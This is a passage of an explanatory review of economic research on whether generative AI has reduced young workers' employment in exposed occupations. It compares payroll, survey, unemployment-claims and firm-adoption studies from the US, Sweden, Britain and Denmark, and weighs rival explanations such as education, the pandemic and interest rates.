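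Starting from 2019 makes the AI estimate look larger. The estimate was already −0.59 in 2018, so the decline from 2018 to 2025 is about 0.9 points. The 2022 estimate of −0.64 is also hard to attribute to AI, because ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year. The large drop between 2024 and 2025 fits an AI effect better.

### Why the two studies disagree

The mix of countries is unlikely to explain this result. When Lambert and Schindler analysed the United States alone, they still found that the junior share of hires was significantly linked to remote work but not to AI.

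The definition of "junior" is a more likely cause. Lambert and Schindler's seniority-based category covered about 67% of US hires in 2019, so it is far broader than workers in their early twenties. A 45-year-old who takes a basic clerical job could count as junior in the résumé data but not in the age-based replication. If remote work leads firms to replace such workers with more experienced recruits of the same age, only the résumé data would show the change.

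The two samples also cover different workers. The résumé data come mainly from LinkedIn, where professionals are more likely than manual workers to have a profile, while ADP's records include everyone on a sampled firm's full-time payroll. The Stanford team copied Lambert and Schindler's state-by-occupation regression for new hires, which did not use the weights Revelio supplies to correct for uneven coverage.

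Uneven coverage could matter a great deal because the two exposure scores usually agree, so a regression that includes both relies on the occupations where they differ. Receptionists and tellers have high AI exposure but must usually be on site, while therapists and some social workers can work remotely but have relatively low AI exposure. A data source that misses many receptionists could give a different answer from one that includes them. Lambert and Schindler's checks suggest that such jobs influence the results. When they left out office and administrative support, their remote-work estimate for new hires shrank from −1.42 to −1.11. This was the largest change from dropping any occupational group, though the estimate remained significant.

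Rerunning the résumé regression with junior workers defined by age would show how much of the conflict between the two studies comes from the definition. If AI became the stronger predictor, the studies would be describing different groups of workers. If remote work remained the stronger predictor, the difference would have to come from the samples.

The two explanations may also be connected. Deming suggests that remote work made AI easier to use by separating routine office tasks from the rest of the job and putting them in a form that machines can read. A firm that already handled its junior analysts' work through shared documents and written instructions could more easily give some of it to a chatbot. If so, part of the decline would have required both changes, and a regression that divides that part between them would understate how much they depend on each other.

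## Education and trends that began before ChatGPT

Controlling for education cuts the estimate for young workers by half or more, while controlling for interest rates or remote work changes it only modestly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede the effect of education in the 2026 paper, and also that trends in exposed and less exposed occupations already differed before ChatGPT came out. These are two of the strongest reasons to doubt that AI explains the whole gap.

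### Controlling for graduates at least halves the gap

The control is an occupation's college share, the percentage of its workers who have a college degree. The authors take it from the 2017 American Community Survey, so neither the pandemic nor ChatGPT can have affected it. They sort occupations into fifths by college share and add these to the occupation-by-occupation regression, which then compares occupations with similar proportions of graduates. The table gives the gap between quintiles 5 and 1 for workers aged 22 to 25, in percentage points, with standard errors in brackets:

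| Controls | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 (3.6) | −19.3 (3.3) |
| College share | −9.1 (5.3) | −5.9 (7.5) |
| College share, interest rates and remote work | −8.0 (5.7) | −5.1 (7.5) |

Only the estimates without controls are statistically significant at the 5% level. The estimates with controls are smaller but much less precise. Quintile 1 contains hardly any graduate jobs, so there is very little to compare accountants with. At firms present since 2021, the 95% confidence interval with the college control runs from a shortfall of about 21 points to a gain of about 9, which includes both zero and the original 19-point shortfall.

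Controlling for college share shrinks the estimated gap less if quintile 3 is the comparison group. Quintile 3 includes both truck drivers and schoolteachers, so it overlaps far more with quintile 5 in education. At firms present since 2018, subtracting its coefficient from quintile 5's gives a gap of 16.6 points without controls, 14.0 with college share and 13.6 with all three controls. At firms present since 2021, the figures are 19.3, 15.5 and 13.8. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs therefore still falls well behind that in moderately exposed jobs with similar proportions of graduates. The authors don't publish a standard error for this comparison, so its precision is unknown.

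### A rival cause or another measure of exposure

Something unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling, may have hurt young graduates. People aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 were between 15 and 19 when the pandemic closed US schools in March 2020. If they learned less than earlier classes, employers might hire fewer of them for jobs that depend on a degree. This is a serious rival to the AI explanation because both predict losses mainly among the young.

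Alternatively, a high college share may itself be a sign of exposure to AI. Language models, like students, learn from text. If AI is best at the textbook knowledge that a degree certifies, college share may capture some exposure that β misses. Controlling for college share would then remove part of AI's effect. For this reason, Brynjolfsson and colleagues call education "plausibly a channel through which AI affects work".

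Employment figures alone can't easily separate the two. Here are three invented groups of young workers:

| Group | AI exposure | Graduates | Employment growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse staff | Low | Few | +10% |
| Receptionists | High | Few | 0% |
| Accountants | High | Many | −10% |

Two different explanations would produce these figures. In the first, AI lowered growth by 10 points in every exposed group, and a separate slump in graduate hiring lowered it by another 10 points for accountants. In the second, there was no slump, and AI lowered growth by 10 points for receptionists and 20 for accountants because accountants' work draws more on textbook knowledge. A regression that controls for college education would estimate AI's effect at 10 points in both cases, which is correct in the first but too low in the second.

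Employment in jobs with many graduates and little AI exposure would show whether there was a graduate slump, because it would stagnate in a slump and grow by 10% otherwise. The real data include almost no such jobs.

The authors separately chart occupations in which at least 70% of workers have a degree. None of these occupations is in quintile 1, the least exposed, so the nearest substitute is graduate jobs with moderate exposure, in quintiles 2 and 3. Employment in the graduate occupations fell overall, and exposure made less difference than in the full sample. This looks more like a graduate slump than an effect of AI, but comparing a narrower range of exposure would tend to show a smaller difference anyway.

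In occupations where at most 30% of workers have a degree, employment rose overall but fell in the jobs most exposed to AI. A slump in graduate hiring doesn't easily explain that fall, because these jobs employ few graduates. Pandemic schooling doesn't easily explain it either, because workers aged 26 to 30 show a similar split, and the youngest of them were already 19 when schools closed. A graduate slump and something tied to AI exposure may therefore both have contributed to the decline in entry-level employment.

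In August 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported that the pattern held in occupations with many college graduates and in those with few, and concluded that worse schooling did not drive the results. They now say only that worse schooling cannot fully explain the results. In occupations with few graduates, they originally found a split by AI exposure among workers up to age 40, but in the 2026 data they report it only up to age 30.

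They treat the estimates with and without the college control as the ends of a range, roughly 9 to 18 points at firms present since 2018. This is a sensible way to express the uncertainty, but AI's true effect could lie outside the range because other influences on exposed jobs could distort both estimates.

### Scoring jobs for textbook knowledge and experience

If AI replaces codified knowledge more easily than tacit knowledge, young people should lose most in jobs that rely on textbook learning, while jobs that rely on experience should hold up better. To examine this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues had a language model score every job in the ADP records:

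1. They gave GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, 7,514 job titles with ADP's description of each job.
2. They taught it the distinction with examples from O*NET. Mathematics, law, medicine and programming counted as codified, while mechanical work, counselling, negotiation and managing staff counted as tacit.
3. The model rated each job from 1 to 10 for codified knowledge and, in a separate request, from 1 to 10 for tacit knowledge.
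4. The authors averaged the ratings of all job titles that share an SOC code.
5. They labelled each occupation high or low on each scale, depending on whether it scored above the average for workers in November 2022.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge than in those that rely on it less. Among older workers, employment grew faster in occupations that rely heavily on tacit knowledge. Both results fit the paper's explanation.

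The scores are rough. Every job title counts equally in an occupation's average, whether it has ten workers or 10,000, and the appendix doesn't describe any check against human ratings.

A bigger problem is that the codified score is close to a measure of education. The instructions to the model define codified knowledge as "formal, documented, taught through education". The paper's main text describes the index as based on the formal education an occupation requires, whereas the appendix describes it as based on the model's ratings. Under either description, occupations with high codified scores will mostly be ones that employ many graduates.

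Unsurprisingly, the codified result stops being statistically significant once the regression controls for college share. With that control, the regression tests whether young people do worse in the more textbook-based of two occupations with the same proportion of graduates. A clear effect would have been good evidence that education is the channel through which AI acts. Its absence isn't strong evidence against the idea, because the two measures probably overlap too much to separate.

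The result on tacit knowledge for experienced workers still holds after controlling for college. It supports the idea that experience has become more valuable, but it doesn't explain why beginners have fallen behind.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue in their public summary that education alone would not naturally predict employment losses concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks. This is probably their best argument against education as an alternative explanation, but they have not yet tested whether the automation result holds after controlling for education.

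### The pandemic gain and its reversal

In August 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues claimed that AI exposure had not predicted young workers' employment in earlier years, explicitly including the pandemic. They repeated the claim that November. The 2026 paper gives a very different account.

For that paper, the authors used firms present since January 2018 and ran the occupation-by-occupation regression again for each month, always measuring from November 2022. The results show how young workers in quintile 5 stood relative to those in quintile 1:

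| Period | Relative position (2018–2019 = 0) |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 0 |
| Mid-2020 | +13 points |
| November 2022 | About 0 |
| June 2026 | −17 points |

Employment among exposed young workers has therefore fallen about 30 points since mid-2020. The first 13 points erased the pandemic gain, and the other 17 took employment below its pre-pandemic level.

The gain makes sense because much office work could continue from home. In 2020, hiring fell less in exposed jobs than in other jobs, and departures fell more. Part of the 13 points probably reflects job losses in quintile 1 rather than growth in quintile 5.

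The reason the authors missed this in 2025 is less clear. They don't include the new account of the earlier years in their list of changes since then. The panel behind the original 13% finding starts in January 2021, when the pandemic gain was already reversing, so it has no normal period for comparison.

### Signs of trouble in early 2022

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) use entirely different records in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* and also find that the problems began before ChatGPT's release. Several of them are affiliated with the Stanford lab that published the payroll study. Microsoft, which sells AI products, helped fund the lead author's work.

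US states report each month how many people are claiming unemployment benefits and what broad kind of work they last did. Frank and colleagues divide the count for each of 22 occupational groups by the number of people employed in that group, which approximates the risk that a worker in the group is claiming benefits. Their data run from January 2015 to October 2025. They score each group using the same task ratings as the Stanford study, and the scores range from 0.07 for construction to 0.74 for computing and mathematics.

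The team estimates that the risk is usually 20% to 80% lower for a fully exposed group than for an unexposed one. This gap began shrinking sharply in early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. In the most exposed groups, risk rose before ChatGPT's release and then levelled off. If AI had been the cause, risk should have kept rising as more firms adopted it.

An earlier AI tool is unlikely to explain the rise in risk. GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers, became publicly available in June 2022, but risk also rose in office administration, engineering and legal work.

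The estimate depends on the start date chosen. When Frank and colleagues assume AI's effect began in November 2022, they find a large increase in risk for exposed workers. The increase is no longer significant once they allow exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates.

The unemployment claims data are good evidence about timing but weaker evidence about young workers. They have no breakdown by age, and new graduates often don't qualify for benefits. People also claim benefits after losing a job, while the Stanford gap comes from reduced hiring. The rise in unemployment risk began from an unusually low point, and risk has been close to its pre-pandemic level since ChatGPT's release.

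### Graduates' first jobs

To cover new graduates, Frank and colleagues used about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles from Revelio Labs. They measured whether each graduating class was getting its usual share of exposed jobs:

job gap = 100 × (share of new exposed jobs − share of all new jobs) ÷ share of all new jobs

If the class of 2022 takes 20% of all first jobs in a given month but only 18% of the first jobs in the most exposed tenth of occupations, its job gap is −10%.

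The classes of 2013 to 2020 followed nearly the same path, taking more than their share of exposed jobs in the first few months after graduation. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did significantly worse, both before and after ChatGPT's release. In the least exposed tenth of occupations, the team found no significant difference in any period.

Recent classes also got fewer well-paid jobs. After ChatGPT's release, the class of 2022 was under-represented in every tenth of the salary range except the lowest three. The problem may therefore be a general shortage of good first jobs rather than one specific to jobs exposed to AI.

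The team also found that graduates who took exposed jobs had usually searched for less time than their classmates. The classes of 2023 and 2024 appeared to reverse this pattern, but the data covered them for less time than earlier classes. When the team counted only jobs that started within 12 months of graduation, the class of 2023 fit the usual pattern.

The study also tests whether AI has made textbook learning less valuable. It compares about three million course syllabi with O*NET tasks to measure how much of each degree programme covered work that AI can help with. After ChatGPT's release, graduates of programmes that covered more of this work found first jobs slightly sooner. Those who entered highly exposed occupations also earned slightly more than similar graduates with less of this coursework. If AI had devalued that knowledge, these graduates should have done worse.

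This counts mildly against the idea that AI has replaced codified knowledge. But the differences are small, and more able students may have chosen these courses. The newest syllabi date from 2017. In the same analysis, the extra pay associated with exposed jobs fell by about 70% after ChatGPT's release, which fits the AI explanation. Revelio estimates these salaries with a model, so they are less reliable than payroll records.

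### The Stanford reply

In their 2026 paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed jobs had weakened before ChatGPT. But they argue that a return to normal after the pandemic would have stopped once exposed young workers were back at their 2018–2019 position. These workers had reached that position by late 2022, but the decline continued for more than three years.

This is a fair point against a simple rebound, but the decline doesn't seem to have sped up when ChatGPT arrived. Exposed young workers lost 13 points in the roughly two and a half years before its release and 17 points in the three and a half years after, which is about five points a year in both periods. These averages could hide a pause or a change of pace, but they don't suggest a break in November 2022.

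A hiring boom can also push young employment below its old level without any new cause. Suppose an office normally recruits ten 22-year-olds a year and loses ten older workers. In a boom year it recruits 25, and then it cuts back until it reaches its old size:

| | Recruits | Total staff | Staff aged 22–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 10 | 100 | 40 |
| Boom year | 25 | 115 | 55 |
| One year later | 5 | 110 | 50 |
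| Two years later | 5 | 105 | 45 |
| Three years later | 5 | 100 | 40 |
| Four years later | 10 | 100 | 25 |

In the fourth year, the office is back to its normal size and recruitment, but it has far fewer young staff than before the boom. The people it hired in the boom have turned 26, and the small intakes that followed now make up most of the youngest group. If recruitment stays at ten, the number of young staff returns to 40 over the next three years.

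Over-hiring in 2021 and early 2022 could explain a shortfall that lasts until 2025 or 2026, but the gap should then begin to close. The gap was still widening in June 2026. If it keeps widening through 2027, over-hiring will be a much weaker explanation.

Frank and colleagues responded to the Stanford paper in an October 2026 revision of their own paper. They note that the gap in the Stanford paper widens gradually instead of jumping in November 2022, which fits an earlier start. But a gradual change doesn't rule out AI, because firms would adopt it gradually too. They also argue that a generally weak market for new graduates would explain why the estimate is smaller with an education control. That explanation fits the decline across graduate jobs, but not the fall in exposed jobs that employ few graduates.

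The two studies are easier to reconcile if different causes mattered at different times. Frank and colleagues make a strong case that something other than ChatGPT started the decline in 2022. They explain less about why it continued, because their data on first jobs end in December 2024 and their data on benefit claims end in October 2025. They describe their result as a statement about the past rather than a forecast.

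## Whether other data show the same pattern

The 13% relative decline in young people's employment in AI-exposed work was measured only at employers that use ADP, which are larger and more office-based than the economy as a whole. If the decline is nationwide, it should also appear in other records. It does in several, though some show a much smaller gap, and studies have reached different conclusions about whether the employers that adopted AI are responsible.

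### Too few young developers in the household survey

The Current Population Survey (CPS) covers about 60,000 households a month and comes out within weeks, but it includes very few young people in any one job. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted 23 to 48 software developers, 30 to 63 customer service representatives, and 17 to 41 home health aides in each month of their study period. Estimated employment in these groups often changes by 20% or more from one month to the next.

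Chance alone can produce swings that large. A count of 36 people has a standard error of about six (the square root of 36), or 17%. The change between two separate samples of that size has a standard error of about 24%, so even a 40% fall in young developers' employment could be due to chance.

Pooling occupations into exposure quintiles makes the estimates more precise, but not enough to detect a 13-point gap. With about 700 young respondents per quintile, the difference in growth between two quintiles would have a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points, so even a 20-point gap would be only just detectable. Yearly averages are more precise, though less so than averages of 12 independent samples would be, because the survey interviews the same households several times.

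This may explain why Chandar, one of the three Stanford economists, had reached a different conclusion months earlier. His 2025 study of the CPS did not find systematic differences in employment between more and less exposed occupations, according to Hosseini and Lichtinger. When Thompson asked him why the new paper differed, in *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People*, Chandar said the ADP records allowed much more precision. His answer is fair, but it doesn't establish whether the larger sample revealed a national pattern or one specific to ADP's clients.

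Some of the best-known CPS results are about total employment rather than the employment of young workers in exposed jobs. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) cites work by Yale's Budget Lab that found little relationship between AI exposure and changes in total employment. Exposed young workers are too small a group to change that total much, so the Yale and Stanford results can both be right.

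### Young people with and without degrees

In *AI and Young Adult Jobs*, Ozimek and Goldschlag argue that much of the debate has used the wrong measure. Commentators often cite rising unemployment among recent graduates, but the unemployment rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. Suppose 80 out of 100 young people have jobs and ten are looking. The unemployment rate is ten out of 90, or 11%. If five of the ten give up looking, the rate drops to 6%, although nobody has found a job.

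Ozimek and Goldschlag prefer the employment rate, which stays at 80% in this example. They found that it had fallen among 22- to 25-year-olds with and without degrees, and slightly more among those without. Excluding students made little difference, and college enrolment was about the same as three years earlier. They conclude that the puzzle is why young people of all kinds, not just graduates, are falling behind.

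This is good evidence against the popular claim that AI has hurt new graduates in particular, but it doesn't test the Stanford finding directly. Ozimek and Goldschlag sort people by education, not by the AI exposure of their jobs. A graduate who fails to find work as an analyst and takes a job in a shop still counts as employed in their data, but the switch widens the Stanford gap between more and less exposed jobs.

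They also doubt that AI could have hurt many young people without degrees, because too few of them do work it can replace. Call-centre workers made up 2.7% of employed young people between 2018 and 2021, and data entry workers 0.2%. But those two occupations are only examples, and receptionists, bank tellers and office clerks also have high exposure scores, so the affected group could be much larger.

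### A much smaller gap in the American Community Survey

The latest data that Brynjolfsson and colleagues could use from the annual American Community Survey (ACS) were for 2024. They averaged ADP's monthly counts by year to match it, then compared employment growth in exposure quintiles 5 and 1 from 2022 to 2024. The table gives the gap for workers aged 22 to 25, in percentage points:

| Data | Gap between quintiles 5 and 1 | 95% confidence interval |
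|---|---|---|
| ACS, everyone employed | −2.2 | −5.5 to +1.1 |
| ACS, full-time civilian employees | −1.9 | −5.9 to +2.0 |
| ADP analysis sample | −13.2 | Not given |

The ADP number matches the 2025 headline figure only by coincidence. It comes from raw headcounts, without a regression, and the same gap had grown to about 20.5 points by mid-2026.

The ACS estimate is too close to zero to establish a national gap. Its confidence interval also excludes 13 points by a wide margin, so sampling error in the survey can't explain the discrepancy. Differences in who counts as a worker can't explain it either. The second row leaves out the armed forces, unpaid family workers, the self-employed and part-timers, which brings the survey closer to ADP's full-time payrolls, but the gap hardly changes.

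The two sources agree much better in some industries than in others. The next table uses the ACS sample of full-time civilian employees, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Sector | Gap in ACS | Gap in ADP |
|---|---|---|
| Professional, information and finance | −21.3 (−35.3 to −7.2) | −23.1 |
| Goods-producing | +5.7 (−2.3 to +13.6) | −3.7 |
| Trade, transport and utilities | −4.9 (−14.2 to +4.3) | −10.9 |
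| Education, health and public administration | +24.5 (+10.4 to +38.6) | −7.4 |
| Leisure and other services | −1.5 (−14.1 to +11.1) | −8.0 |

In professional, information and financial services, the ACS supports the ADP payroll records. Its estimate of the gap between quintiles 1 and 5 is imprecise, mainly because growth in quintile 1 is hard to measure. The decline in quintile 5, the most exposed jobs, is clearer. Young people's employment in these jobs fell by 8% in the ACS (confidence interval about 4% to 12%) and by 6% in the ADP data. This is the strongest survey evidence for the Stanford result, because it doesn't depend on which employers buy ADP's services. But the same industries are central to the interest-rate and over-hiring explanations, so the agreement confirms that the decline happened but doesn't show why.

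The ACS and ADP data conflict most in education, health and public administration. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs grew in both datasets, by 13% in the ACS and 7% in ADP. In the least exposed jobs, it fell by 12% in the ACS but rose by 15% in ADP.

ADP's tilt towards professional services explains little of the overall discrepancy. Weighting ADP's five sector gaps by its own employment shares gives an average of about −13 points, while weighting them by national shares gives about −11. The calculation is rough because the exposure quintiles are spread unevenly across sectors, but it suggests that reweighting the ADP sample by broad industry would not bring its results close to those from the ACS.

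Brynjolfsson and colleagues also raise the possibility that young people have moved to employers outside the ADP sample. If 100 young bookkeepers leave ADP's clients and find the same work at other firms, the payroll records show a loss of 100 jobs and the national survey shows no change. The divergence would be real among ADP's clients but partly offset by hiring at other firms.

### How new survey weights affect the comparison

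Part of the discrepancy may come from a change in the ACS weights. The Census Bureau gives each respondent a weight, the number of people that respondent represents, and adjusts the weights to match its population estimates. For 2024, it changed how it estimates international migration, which changed the weights.

A change in weights can look like a change in employment. Suppose the survey reaches 100 young warehouse workers in 2022 and each represents 100 people, for an estimate of 10,000. In 2024 it reaches 105, but each now represents only 95 people. The estimate falls slightly, to 9,975, even though the survey reached 5% more warehouse workers.

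The Census Bureau notes that the revision affected non-householders most, such as adults who live with their parents. Among young workers, 73% of those in quintile 1 are non-householders, compared with 62% in quintile 5. The average weight also fell more in quintile 1 than in quintile 5 between 2022 and 2024. This larger drop lowers estimated growth in quintile 1, the comparison group, and makes the gap look smaller.

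As a check, Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted respondents without applying the weights. The gap for full-time civilian employees was then −4.2 points instead of −1.9. In education, health and public administration, quintile 1 rose by about 5% instead of falling by 12%, and the positive gap was 11.2 points instead of 24.5.

Raw counts also depend on who answers the survey, which is one reason surveys use weights. The check therefore shows that the revision matters, but it doesn't give a better estimate of the true gap. Even in the unweighted figures, about nine of ADP's 13 points do not appear in the ACS. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the size of the divergence "appears specific to the ADP sample" and argue that its direction is consistent, but outside professional services the evidence for even the direction is weak.

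### Government hiring records

US employers report each worker's pay to their state every quarter, and the Census Bureau links these reports to follow workers from job to job. The resulting records cover many more workers than the CPS and are not limited to employers that use ADP. According to Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (2026), the records' main drawback is that they identify a worker's industry but not their occupation. They also arrive four to six months late.

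*You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper (Tucker, 2026), measures AI exposure by industry and state. Accounting firms in Texas, for example, could form one group. The paper compares employment among workers aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed fifth of these groups with employment in the rest. Over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, regression-adjusted early-career employment fell by 12% in the most exposed fifth, while employment in less exposed industries stayed stable.

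The number of young people hired dropped immediately and stayed low, which was the main reason employment fell. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but it is measured relative to employment, so it can recover while the number of hires stays low. For example, if an industry employs 100 young people and hires 20 a year, its hiring rate is 20%. If employment falls to 80 and hiring to 16, the rate is again 20%, although four fewer young people are hired each year.

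Tucker's study agrees with the Stanford study on which ages were affected and on the role of hiring. Its 12% is close to the Stanford 13%, but the two figures measure different things. Tucker's data classify workers by industry, so a receptionist at a hospital counts as a hospital worker. The Stanford regression controlled for differences between firms, while Tucker's estimate relies on differences between industries. A slump in exposed industries could therefore produce the 12% even if AI had no effect.

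Tucker has some evidence against such a slump. The link between exposure and lower early-career employment appears across most sectors, although a handful dominate the most exposed group. Highly exposed industries are also not especially sensitive to unexpected changes in monetary policy. Tucker estimates that such changes could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in early-career employment, or about three of the 12 points. That is more than interest rates explain in the Stanford team's occupation-level regressions, but it leaves most of the decline unexplained.

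The evidence on timing is mixed. A comparison with both older workers and less exposed industries gives some sign that trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic. But when ChatGPT came out, hiring of young workers fell abruptly relative to hiring of older workers in the same industries, both for new jobs and to replace people who had left. The Stanford data show no obvious change of pace at that point, so Tucker's hiring result is the better evidence of a break in late 2022.

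An immediate break also fits the AI explanation slightly less well, since employers took longer to change how they worked. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms may have stopped recruiting for jobs they expected AI to take over. They note that companies began mentioning AI more often in calls with investors in the last quarter of 2022, and that some prominent employers publicly linked hiring changes to AI in early 2023. They cannot test this explanation directly with their data.

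### Sweden and Britain

The foreign study closest in method to the one behind the 13% finding comes from Sweden. Lodefalk and three co-authors used employment registers to compare occupations more and less exposed to AI within the same employers. According to Hosseini and Lichtinger, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations had fallen by about 5.5% relative to less exposed ones since ChatGPT's release. Employment of people over 50 in exposed jobs rose slightly.

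The Swedish estimate is less than half the original Stanford figure but close to the 5% that the Stanford regression gave with its original filters and data through June 2026. The two studies cover different countries and periods, so the match may be a coincidence. Still, the Swedish result makes a modest within-firm decline more plausible than the statistically insignificant US estimate does alone. According to ProMarket, the Swedish team found slower hiring of the youngest workers, especially in exposed occupations where many young women work, but little evidence that AI had reduced the total number of jobs.

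British data show a similar weakness in junior roles. Bank Underground's *Generative AI* (2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, describes a study by the economist Bouke Klein Teeselink. In that study, firms with high AI exposure cut employment by 4.5%, almost entirely in junior positions, and became 16 percentage points less likely to advertise new vacancies. King's College London (2025), where Klein Teeselink works, reports that employment fell by 9.6% at high-paying firms and hardly at all at low-paying ones.

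The British figures cover junior roles rather than an age group, so they are not another estimate of the Stanford gap. Like the Stanford estimates, they rely on AI exposure rather than actual use, and the large difference between high-paying and low-paying firms could also reflect a slump in professional work. The evidence from abroad makes it harder to attribute the pattern to something specific to ADP or the United States, but rising interest rates and cutbacks at technology companies remain possible explanations because both also occurred in Europe.

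### Why researchers compare firms that adopt AI

A more direct approach is to compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't. A slump in demand for accountants should lead both kinds of firm to cut junior accounting jobs, whereas AI should cause larger cuts at the firms that use it. Researchers measure the change in junior employment at each kind of firm and subtract one from the other, a method called difference-in-differences.

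This removes the effect of a shock that hits an occupation everywhere, which the Stanford regression cannot do. It works less well when firms respond to AI before adopting it, or when adopters have other reasons to cut junior jobs. These four invented cases show the problem:

| What happens | Junior jobs at adopter | Junior jobs at non-adopter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for the occupation slumps everywhere | −10% | −10% | 0 |
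| Both firms stop recruiting because they expect AI to do the work | −10% | −10% | 0 |
| AI replaces juniors at the adopter | −10% | 0% | −10 points |
| The adopter has a new manager who buys AI tools and separately moves junior work abroad | −10% | 0% | −10 points |

AI causes the losses in the second and third cases, but the method detects only the third. The fourth looks the same as the third even though AI isn't the cause. Subtraction removes the part of an effect that both groups share, so economists call that part the "missing intercept".

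Adoption is also hard to measure. If an adopter cuts junior jobs by 10% because of AI, and a supposed non-adopter cuts them by 5% because its staff quietly use chatbots, the measured difference is only five points.

### American firms that recruit AI integrators

To identify adopters, Hosseini and Lichtinger searched job adverts for words related to generative AI, then used a language model to pick out those for "integrators", people whose job is to build the technology into the firm's work. A firm counts as an adopter if it has posted at least one such advert. By March 2025, 10,433 of about 281,000 firms (3.7%) had done so, and these firms accounted for about 16% of employment in the data.

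Junior employment at adopters and non-adopters followed parallel trends from 2015 to 2022. It began falling at adopters in the first quarter of 2023, and after six quarters it had fallen about 9% relative to non-adopters. Senior employment showed no break in trend. Comparing juniors with seniors at the same firm, which removes anything that affects the whole firm equally, also showed a decline of about 9% for juniors.

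At firms that adopted AI, junior employment in highly exposed occupations fell by about 7% relative to less exposed ones between late 2022 and early 2025, beyond any such difference at non-adopters. Tasks exposed to AI also became less common in adopters' adverts for junior jobs, but not in those for senior jobs. This suggests that firms changed the content of junior work as well as the number of junior workers, which is a more specific finding than any in the payroll data.

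When the researchers lined firms up by the date of their first integrator advert, they found no significant difference in the eight quarters before it. Junior employment began to fall about two quarters after the advert and was 8% lower after eight quarters. They also found no sign that junior workers at adopting firms were unusually sensitive to interest rates.

The main weakness is that firms choose when to recruit AI specialists. A company might do so as part of a wider reorganisation that would have reduced junior hiring anyway. Controls for the firm, its industry and earlier trends make this explanation less likely, but they can't account for a decision that affects only juniors and coincides with adoption.

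Adopters also seem too few to explain a large national decline. If junior employment fell by 9% at firms with 16% of all jobs, and juniors made up the same share of jobs there as elsewhere, total junior employment would fall by about 1.4%. AI's effect could be larger if many other firms use it without hiring specialists, or hire less because they expect to use it. Hosseini and Lichtinger acknowledge that they miss some adopters, and that comparing adopters with other firms can't measure effects common to both (the "missing intercept" problem).

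### The Danish decline was no larger at adopters

The strongest evidence against blaming AI adoption comes from Denmark. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses a late-2024 survey of about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The workers were in 11 occupations with high AI exposure, including accountants, software developers, customer support specialists and office clerks. Statistics Denmark linked their answers to official records of jobs, hours and pay up to December 2024.

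Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations as the Stanford team. They then split workplaces by whether employers encouraged staff to use chatbots, and found that the employers who did had not driven the decline. Encouraging chatbot use made no detectable difference to total employment, the mix of people hired or the number of early-career workers. The result was the same where employers also paid for a company chatbot and trained their staff.

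This comparison has several strengths. About 43% of employers encouraged chatbot use, so adopters were not a small, unusual group. Firm characteristics explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within an occupation, which means adopters and non-adopters looked much alike. Denmark also has low hiring and firing costs, similar to those in the United States, so employers could have adjusted their workforce.

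However, many workers at the non-adopters also used AI. Where employers offered no encouragement, chatbot or training, about 41% of workers had used a chatbot at work and 7% used one every day. Where employers offered all three, the shares were 93% and 28%. The study therefore compares heavier use with lighter use. If heavier use were driving the decline, some difference should still have appeared, but the comparison would miss any effect that both groups shared.

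Humlum and Vestergaard argue that such shared effects were small. In their model, adopters affect other firms only if their own employment or pay changes first, and neither changed. They also note that the 11 occupations kept a stable 20% share of the country's total hours and earnings. The first argument does not cover firms that cut hiring because they expect AI to improve, a risk that Humlum and Vestergaard mention. The 20% share includes workers of all ages, so it could stay stable even if work shifted from younger to older staff.

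The Danish and American studies may disagree because they define adoption differently. A firm can encourage staff to use a chatbot just by sending an email, but recruiting someone to rebuild its work around AI is a much larger commitment. Plausibly, only the second leads to fewer junior jobs. However, Humlum and Vestergaard question how well job adverts capture the use of ordinary chatbots, which firms can adopt without hiring a specialist.

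The Danish records also stop at the end of 2024, before much of the later widening in the ADP data. Extending them to 2026 would show whether the firms that adopted AI early have since begun to hire fewer young people than other firms.
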